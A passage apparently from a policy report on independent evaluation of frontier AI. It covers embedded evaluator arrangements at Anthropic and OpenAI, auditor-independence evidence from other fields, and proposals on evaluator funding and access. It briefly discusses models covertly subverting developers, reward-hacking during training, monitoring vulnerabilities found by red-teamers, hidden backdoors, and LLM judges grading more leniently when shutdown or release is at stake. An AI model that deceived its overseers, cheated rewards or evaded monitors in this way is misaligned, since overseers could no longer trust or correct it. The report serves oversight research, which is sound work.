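Reuters also saw a contract from the companies' existing dealings with evaluators, under which a developer can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Many businesses use such clauses. The control they give depends on what counts as confidential, and OpenAI's published contract excerpts count the evaluator's own work product as confidential, which could cover its conclusions.

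Anthropic replied that the account of its demands did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

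These replies leave much of the story unrefuted. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve some evaluators' reports, a month after Amodei had promised publication without editorial control. OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text, which doesn't rule out approval over parts of it, and didn't say what it had wanted on 5 October. The unnamed sources may have had a motive to talk, since publicity helps an evaluator in a difficult negotiation. But Mikita Balesni, who worked at OpenAI until about the start of October, supports part of their account of the company. He later wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", given what Altman had already promised. He was describing access, however, so the claim about editorial control at OpenAI still depends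 on the anonymous sources.

The precautions would also have had drawbacks. An observer learns which questions the evaluators are asking, and an engineer is less likely to volunteer a worry in front of one. The rule against working for two developers at once is easier to justify, but it would make evaluations harder to staff, because few people are qualified to do them. METR reached agreements with both companies, so if either adopted the rule, it must apply to individuals rather than whole organisations.

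### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to its internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the access as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (the design of the model). According to Clubic, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment, and will consider sharing architectural details when the stakes justify it.

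Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides agreed on in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed. These are much better terms than METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, when OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

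METR accepted some restrictions in return. The six signed confidentiality terms and work apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents METR's other experts from checking the evidence behind the team's conclusions before publication.

Anthropic set up a system of three tiers for evaluators in general, and METR alone has the most generous terms.

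- In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the middle tier, they get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute publicly.
- In the highest tier, they have access like an employee's, with publication rights similar to those in the middle tier.

SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic's right of approval is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's claim to control its own reports, unless Anthropic has agreed to use that right only for confidential material.

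Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights once the current review is finished. Starting new partners on limited terms makes sense because a company can't easily take back a secret. But it means SecureBio will write its review knowing that Anthropic will read it before deciding whether to expand its access and rights. Anthropic could remove much of this pressure by publishing criteria for that decision that don't depend on what the evaluator finds. It could also let an evaluator publish its first report without approval if the report used no confidential information.

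Anthropic based the arrangement on banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider can. Anthropic admitted that the comparison wasn't perfect. The largest difference is that METR works at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Another is the number of evaluators. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some things unreviewed. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Both men sell security services and neither was involved in the arrangement, but Krell's point about volume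 fits what happened in August, when three investigators at OpenAI had to leave most of their reading to AI agents.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI took a month longer to announce its terms. In the meantime it dismissed three of its own safety researchers, Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside team.

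OpenAI says the three researchers mishandled sensitive information. In a statement to the Wall Street Journal, reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a spokesperson said that an internal investigation had confirmed this and that the three had broken the company's rules on accessing and handling such information. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said that the misconduct went beyond that, and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns.

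The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally, without details, that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes in full. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, and he denied sharing any.

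OpenAI and the researchers agree that communication with outsiders was part of the reason OpenAI gave. They disagree about whether any of it broke a rule, and whether the rule was the true motive. OpenAI hasn't published the evidence that would settle this, and it may have legal reasons not to. The researchers have an interest in clearing their names, but they made specific claims that OpenAI could contradict with documents if the claims were false.

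On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they asked the company to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its safety staff and outsiders. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators. They also warned in the letter that the dismissals had frightened former colleagues. Wang said the message to staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". Balesni said some colleagues feared that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

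All of the public evidence for this chilling effect comes from the people OpenAI dismissed. Current employees have mostly kept quiet, which may be because they are afraid, or because they think OpenAI was right or don't want to discuss colleagues in public. The argument for expecting an effect is stronger than the evidence that one has occurred. Even if OpenAI acted in good faith, staff who know that three colleagues lost their jobs after talking to evaluators, but not which conversation broke the rules, are safest saying less than the rules allow. Without discussing the three cases, OpenAI could limit the damage by telling staff in writing what they may share with evaluators and promising not to discipline anyone who keeps to it.

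An embedded evaluator benefits a lot from employees' willingness to talk. Internal systems show what people recorded, but an evaluator usually has to ask to learn why somebody ignored an alert or which experiment a team decided not to run.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. thezvi quotes much of the announcement. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators may see checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and can talk to the relevant researchers. The first assessments focus on whether OpenAI's models behave as intended and its safeguards work during training and internal use.

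Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months to examine four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Dividing the assessment this way is good because each claim could be false and Apollo's findings on one don't decide the others.

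METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. (In reinforcement learning, a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks, and it sometimes learns to get them by cheating.) METR sets its own priorities within that run and can search for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. The two organisations have a preliminary agreement on a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring, but haven't settled its scope.

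Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Both organizations intend to do a second study of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would examine, among other things, how test results affect release decisions. That matters more to the public than the quality of the tests, since good tests are of little use if nobody acts on them.

Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", which seems fair. The work could make models safer, but it shouldn't count as an outside check. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its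 independence, but an evaluator may still find it harder to be impartial about a possible buyer.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

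This rule is defensible because engineers speculate and misremember, and one careless remark in a report could mislead thousands of readers. A formal attestation is also stronger evidence than a remark, because OpenAI would have to answer for it if it were false. But the rule gives OpenAI the most control over facts that exist only in people's memories, since Apollo has no document to cite instead. OpenAI also learns which employees said what, unless Apollo can request an attestation without revealing its source, which may be impossible in a small team.

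When OpenAI declines to attest, readers will know that something is missing, which is better than arrangements like silent exit. But they won't know whether OpenAI declined because the engineer was wrong or because the company was embarrassed. Apollo could make refusals easier to interpret by publishing how many attestations it requested, how many OpenAI gave, and the general subject of those OpenAI refused.

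The table compares the arrangements at both companies.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six staff) | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, without customer data, privileged material or architecture | No veto; redactions in fixed categories, which METR may dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Narrow | Needs Anthropic's approval |
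| Faculty at Anthropic | Model tests, simulated attacks, and whether models behave as intended | More limited than METR's | More limited than METR's |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose major redactions |
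| Apollo at OpenAI (six staff, four months) | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Two reports; no redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable; attestation rule for what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results, safety documents and researchers | Nothing about models that are only for internal use |
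| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs and the internal workings of models | Internal models and systems, using Goodfire's own tools | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Critics objected that the agreements weren't what Altman had promised in September. Few objected to the choice of evaluators or to the subjects. Mowshowitz pointed out that the evaluators are there for short pilots, can't read the company's Slack messages, and can speak only to certain people. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the voluntary accord that AI companies had signed at the White House, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluator's team and chooses which staff they can speak to. It also reported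 that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

The three dismissed researchers, who knew OpenAI's systems and had worked closely with METR, argued that this structure makes it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants. Their argument is about what the terms permit, so it would hold even if OpenAI never used them to hide anything.

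METR's own proposals are a useful standard of comparison. After the Hugging Face attack, it asked for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, July). In October it published a broader plan for assessing the danger of losing control of AI. The alignment assessment would cover a developer's internal incidents and whether training might be suppressing evidence of something worse. METR wanted evaluators who run their own experiments to have about the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions. It also asked developers to allow private staff interviews and prompt publication, and to disclose any limits on access and any redactions.

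OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR is "less expansive" than this plan, which would involve a broad survey of misalignment. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, called the agreement's scope "extremely narrow". The agreement would cover an incident like the Hugging Face attack only if the agents came from the selected training run.

OpenAI responds that it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that nobody has yet standardised the rules for this kind of work. The security concern is real, because an organisation holding several developers' secrets is an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its public systems. It believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

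Security alone can't explain why OpenAI's terms differ from Anthropic's. METR has the same defences and could leak to the same rivals whichever company it evaluates, yet Anthropic gave six people from METR access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. OpenAI may have secrets that are harder to protect, but it hasn't explained what they are. Secrecy also wouldn't justify leaving out the job Amodei put first on his list, which is checking whether a company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mowshowitz observed that none of the four assessments of OpenAI includes this check. An evaluator could do much of it with records of who approved what and when, which seldom contain anything a competitor could use.

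One advantage of a narrow scope is depth. Six people with access to a whole large company may learn a little about everything, whereas a team that studies one training run for months can trace how an unwanted behaviour began and whether it spread. METR has enough money to refuse, so it presumably signed because it expected to learn something worth knowing. However, OpenAI selected the run. It says the run is its largest, and size is a sensible criterion that would be hard to manipulate in its favour, but readers would have more reason for confidence if METR chose the run next time.

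OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase. Calvin agreed that they were a reasonable step towards something broader, and Mowshowitz said he was glad they existed when nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything. Whether these judgments are too generous depends on what OpenAI does next. Transluce's planned second study and METR's still unsettled monitoring study would both widen the evaluators' access, but OpenAI has not fully committed to either.

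Anthropic came closer to keeping its promise, but only with METR. The first evaluator it announced has fewer rights than METR, and the evaluator for its most sensitive subject, biological and chemical weapons, can't publish without permission. Readers of a system card that mentions an "embedded evaluator" therefore still need to find out which evaluator it was and what terms it worked under.

### Work published so far

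Short projects inside the companies have already led to critical reports. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. On 22 October it published a similar exercise at OpenAI, where a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks and also found new vulnerabilities. A developer can fix weaknesses in a monitoring system before the report appears, which makes publication easier to accept than a finding that its managers broke a commitment.

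In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he listed their use among five principles for legislation. On 23 November, a week after OpenAI signed its agreements, METR's list of publications contained no report from them. Its latest entry was the 5 November review of Anthropic's argument about automated research. If the work at OpenAI began when the parties signed, Transluce's six weeks run to the end of December and Apollo's four months to mid-March 2027.

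## Experiments on auditors and on readers of hedged statements

No published experiment appears to have varied an AI evaluator's dependence on a developer, or the wording of a system card, and measured the effect. Researchers have instead counted ties to industry. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a conflict of interest in one in three peer-reviewed papers on language technology, but did not establish whether the conflicts changed the findings. The evidence on cause and effect comes from other fields, where experimenters changed who paid the auditor or which words the reader saw.

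The nearest AI experiment tested language models that grade other models. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three language models judge 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe. They varied one sentence in the instructions that told the judge what its scores would mean for the model under test: retraining, permanent shutdown or release to millions of users. In 58 of 72 comparisons, the judges were at least as lenient with the sentence as without it. In the largest shift, the share of subtly harmful answers that one judge flagged fell from 33.1% to 23.3%, or by about 15 answers in 150. A keyword search of that judge's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences.

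This is a practical problem because developers use models to grade many of their tests. But the experiment didn't test dependence, since the consequences fell on the model under test rather than on the judge. The researchers had expected the prospect of release to make the judges stricter, but it produced the largest drop. The judges don't seem to have been simply protecting another model.

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

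The best evidence on auditor dependence comes from an Indian state that requires heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules already barred auditors from serving one plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification, but these safeguards had not worked. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

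Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
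- Staff from engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants that were still under the old rules, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

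| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne-particle readings that auditors put just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne-particle readings that back-checks put in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Under the old rules, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks found that 59% were. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

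These figures also roughly show how informative an audit was to the regulator, assuming that auditors never failed a reading that was within the limit. Under the old rules they passed about 65% of the readings that were over the limit, so a pass was only about 1.5 times as likely for a reading within the limit as for one over it. Under the new rules they passed about 14% of the readings over the limit, and the ratio rose to about 7. Under the old rules, a regulator who saw a pass could be 66% confident that the reading was within the limit. Under the new rules, the regulator could be 92% confident.

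Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the plants with the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the change.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below plants under the old rules about six months after the last audits. The drop was clear only for water pollution, and it came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator reserved those for large violations. The proportion of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also influence the 0.21 estimate, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

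Every plant under the new rules got the full set of changes, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another, because back-checks would do little if plants could still look for a lenient auditor, and random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the work. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy in the second year, the pollution they reported rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, although its timing wasn't randomised.

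People who cite the experiment sometimes overlook that its result supports the package of changes as a whole, not each change separately. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a proposal for auditing AI systems, presents it as evidence that audits are more accurate when a common pool pays for them. Duflo and colleagues think that plants would still look for favourable auditors under a pool without random assignment.

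### Drug trials paid for by manufacturers

Medicine offers many more cases, but nobody assigns sponsors to trials at random. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 systematic review, covers 75 papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with those with other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies were favourable on each measure, about 64% of sponsored studies would report favourable results and about 67% would reach favourable conclusions.

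Standard checks on method didn't explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most checks and better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment), but their conclusions matched their own results less often. That is a good reason to look at the scores in a system card before the developer's interpretation of them.

The comparison has a weakness, because companies may sponsor trials of drugs they expect to succeed or test them against weak competitors. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that they do both. Oostrom therefore compared trials that tested the same combinations of psychiatric drugs but had different sponsors. For example, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor was the only funder of 14 trials against Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in one of the three trials with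 other funding.

Across the whole data set, a drug looked 49% more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial. Sponsors might have designed their trials differently in ways the data don't record, but the design differences Oostrom could observe explained little of the gap.

Selective publication explained most of the gap. Sponsored trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug did well, and the gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, though other norms were changing at the same time. If AI evaluation works similarly, readers should worry about unpublished tests at least as much as about softened wording in published reports.

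### Bond ratings paid for by issuers

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Until July 1974, Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who used its ratings. It then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978.

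Before the switch, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards they rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which closed the gap. The rise was worth about $51,000 a year in lower interest to an issuer in 1974. Ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

Using Moody's as a benchmark rules out changes in the economy that affected both agencies, but not some other change at S&P in 1974. Such a change would also have to explain why only the bonds with larger conflicts of interest gained.

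*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) interprets the same switch more favourably. It finds that agencies paid by issuers came to predict default more accurately and in a more timely way, relative to those paid by investors, possibly because a contract encourages the issuer to share information that isn't public. On this view, ratings rose partly because they became more accurate.

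The two findings are compatible. If every rating were a fifth of a category too high, investors who knew this could correct for it. Correcting is harder if the agency inflates ratings only for its best customers. AI evaluators face a similar trade-off when they accept a developer's terms in return for internal records. Their reports may be more lenient than those of evaluators without such access and still be more informative.

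### What readers take from a phrase

Experiments on readers are easier to run than experiments on auditors. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) asked 94 people to put numbers on phrases such as "likely". The phrases appeared in sentences that nobody could check, such as a claim that someone's boss has two pets, so people's opinions about the subject couldn't influence their answers much. On average, people gave higher numbers to more confident phrases. But *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites decades of research in which people gave substantially different numbers for the same words.

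The best-known experiments on official wording concern the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which publishes a numerical range for each of its phrases. "Very likely", for example, means a probability of at least 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked members of the public what probabilities they thought the panel's sentences conveyed. The answers tended to be closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the range next to the phrase brought answers closer to the official meaning, but some still didn't match it.

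Defining a term in a separate document therefore isn't enough. This matters for terms like "High" and "Critical", which developers define in their safety frameworks. Anthropic has published no numerical range for its "very low" risk grade. Two readers who both take it to mean less than 1% could still have probabilities in mind that differ by a factor of ten, which is a large difference for a catastrophe.

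Readers also respond differently depending on whether a statement gives the chance of safety or the chance of harm. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that patients are more likely to accept a drug when told it has a 90% chance of no side effects than when told it has a 10% chance of side effects, and recommends stating the chance of harm. A developer that reports blocking 98% of attacks could add that one in 50 succeeded.

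Hedging also affects how far a finding spreads. In *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (PNAS Nexus, 2024), Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues analysed more than 2 million posts about scientific findings on Twitter (now X) and found that people shared the more uncertain ones less often. This could be because uncertain posts described weaker or duller findings, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They showed people messages that a language model had written with high or low uncertainty and found the same pattern.

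Even if every system card is carefully hedged, the public may mostly see confident versions. For example, if half of the posts about a card dropped its qualifications, and people shared those posts twice as often as the others, two-thirds of the shared copies would lack the qualifications. Putting the qualifications into the sentence that people repeat may not solve this, because people may then share that sentence less. The study was about social media, though, and a regulator's staff who have to read the card may behave differently.

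Readers may also notice a warning without acting on it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that flattered its users. Labels that described the flattery slightly reduced people's trust in the system, by at most 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them. A label saying only that the system was an AI made no measurable difference to how people saw it. Independence statements could have the same weakness. A reader might think less of an evaluator after learning that the developer could block its conclusions, but still remember the model as safe.

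Shorter documents may help readers. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) gave developers, compliance experts and members of the public either a short card about an AI system's risks and benefits or a full report. Those given the card finished their tasks faster on average and did them better. The study didn't vary how cautious the wording was.

Researchers could cheaply test how the wording of system cards affects readers, without needing a developer's permission. They could show readers the same test scores, randomly vary whether the conclusion uses "cannot rule out", a probability or a plain statement, and ask each reader how dangerous they think the model is.

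### How much of this applies to AI evaluators

Like the auditors in Gujarat, AI evaluators are usually chosen by the organisation they examine, which can also drop them. The experiment makes it more plausible that this arrangement biases AI evaluators' reports, as economic theory predicts, but it doesn't show by how much. Some auditors in Gujarat were selling reports for less than the cost of measuring anything, whereas METR takes no fee from developers and has contradicted them in public. The 29% figure therefore can't be taken as the share of AI evaluations that are false.

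The remedy would also be harder to apply to AI evaluations. The Gujarat researchers could draw on more than 30 audit firms each year, and more firms wanted to join than the scheme needed. Any of them could measure any plant. AI evaluators are less interchangeable because a biology specialist can't take over a hacking test, so a random draw might often have only two or three candidates. There are also too few developers for a trial that assigns whole companies to different rules, though researchers could randomise individual tests or model releases instead.

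Gujarat's regulator also had the power to penalize plants. Before the experiment, about 10% of them had lost their water or electricity at least once in a year because of violations. Without such penalties, more accurate audits might not have reduced pollution. Similarly, an accurate report on an AI model will change little if nobody has the authority or the will to act on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes standard terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, but those terms address only the accuracy of the reports.

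Advance registration looks easier to borrow, because nobody has to agree on the right result to notice that one is missing.

Back-checks are probably the hardest part of the Gujarat experiment to copy. There, the second team measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same technology. AI evaluation has no settled equivalent. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness, and METR's estimate for Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. Automated testing has a similar problem, since *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds that an automated auditor's results can be sensitive to the context it receives. If a second evaluator got a different score, readers couldn't tell whether the first evaluator had been lenient or had just used a different method. A bonus for matching the second score would encourage evaluators to copy the checker's method, including its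 mistakes.

A second team could already run a narrower check by taking a random 20% of an evaluator's transcripts, confirming which version of the model produced them, and marking them again by the stated rules. That would catch invented results and selective marking, but not a test that was too easy or a weak effort to bring out the model's abilities.

Planted problems could catch some of those failures. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) recommends checking AI graders against answers of known quality. A regulator could similarly give evaluators a model trained to hide a particular ability and see whether they found it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical scheme, in which whoever hires the inspector secretly changes the thing under inspection. A copy of a model is much easier to alter than a factory's emissions. The check would still cover only the kinds of problem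 someone had thought to plant, and evaluators might try harder if they recognised the test.

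## Proposed and enacted rules on payment, access and publication

Under the Gujarat reforms, the plant being inspected no longer chose or paid its auditor. None of the AI laws described below goes that far. Legislators have concentrated on licensing auditors and, in a few places, requiring developers to hire them. Researchers and evaluators have written more detailed proposals about who should pay, what evaluators should see and who should control the report, but nobody can enforce most of them.

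### Who pays and who chooses

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers pay a compulsory fee in advance into a common fund. An independent administrator would choose an evaluator from a list of approved organisations and pay it from the fund. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the fund, and a public body would approve its budget. The administrator would also keep a reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could block.

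The plan borrows from existing institutions, some of which are weaker precedents than they seem. A 2002 law requires American listed companies to pay fees to a board that oversees their auditors, but each company still hires and pays its own auditor. Since 1992, drug makers have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's review of their trials. They can't choose a more lenient reviewer, because the reviewer is a government agency, but they can still run the trials themselves. The Gujarat experiment is a closer test, because it combined a common pool with random assignment.

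Voluntary funds offer less protection. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. The trust holds the members' contracts, and its trustees must agree before a contract ends early, so Meta can't dismiss a member on its own over an unwelcome ruling. But the board relies on Meta to top up the trust, so the company could still let the board run out of money.

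Another model gives inspectors a financial stake in being right. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how Germany's TÜV inspection bodies began. After a boiler explosion killed someone at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, so the association stood to lose money if it passed a bad one. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, would instead protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This might encourage blunter reports, since developers couldn't threaten to sue, but it would also remove a penalty for careless ones.

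Evaluators can also depend on a developer for income from other work. The evaluators' 2026 open letter, which Tom's Guide reported, opposed any significant business of this kind. If a consulting firm earns $2 million from an evaluation and $50 million from other contracts with the same developer, a harsh report puts 25 times the evaluation fee at risk. Paying only the evaluation fee through a common fund would therefore hardly help. Koivula and Tlaie cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it and ignored signs of fraud.

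The letter's argument is sound, although the letter has no legal force and specialist evaluators would gain if developers couldn't hire large consultancies. A law would have to define "significant". It could limit the share of an evaluator's revenue that comes from a developer, or ban particular services. American law already bars financial auditors from selling some services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues would similarly bar AI evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the developers they assess.

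AEF-1, the voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, bars people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly own its shares. This may rule out some of the most knowledgeable candidates, because former employees of AI companies usually can't sell their shares for some time. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

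Disclosing conflicts of interest is less burdensome than banning them. METR promises to disclose in its reports on companies any conflict of interest it hasn't been able to mitigate. Disclosure makes sense for small ties, but a ban is safer for large ones because the experiment with chatbot labels suggests that a warning may change little.

### What evaluators may see

AEF-1 also sets conditions for the work itself, which *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises. Evaluators need at least to be able to ask the model any question, and ideally to have access to its internal workings. They also need enough time, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. If a developer refuses these conditions, the evaluator can only decline the work or report what was missing.

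A requirement to give evaluators "enough" access is hard to enforce without a definition. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it and time to test it. It combines the first two into three levels, AL1 to AL3.

| What the evaluator gets | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
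|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Sends prompts and reads answers, sometimes with the written reasoning | Also sees the probability of each next word and some internal activity, and can retrain the model on chosen data | Can also inspect and change the internal activity in full, and set the goal of the retraining |
| Training data | Topics and sources the developer excluded | The share of the data that could help with both harmful and legitimate work | A full breakdown, with controlled searches |
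| The developer's own tests | Assurances about the results | Methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | A list | Performance figures and the settings that trigger them | The safeguards themselves, to test directly |

Deeper access can reveal behavior that no reasonable amount of prompting would. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who can only send prompts has less than a 10% chance of seeing it in 1,000 attempts, and would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance. A tester who knows which answer to look for, and can see the probability the model assigns to each next word, can calculate the rate almost immediately.

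The three kinds of access can't fully replace one another. Charnock and colleagues note that backdoors, meaning hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, are very hard to find from prompts alone, even with complete documentation of the training data. Extra documents also help little if a team has no time to read them. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model.

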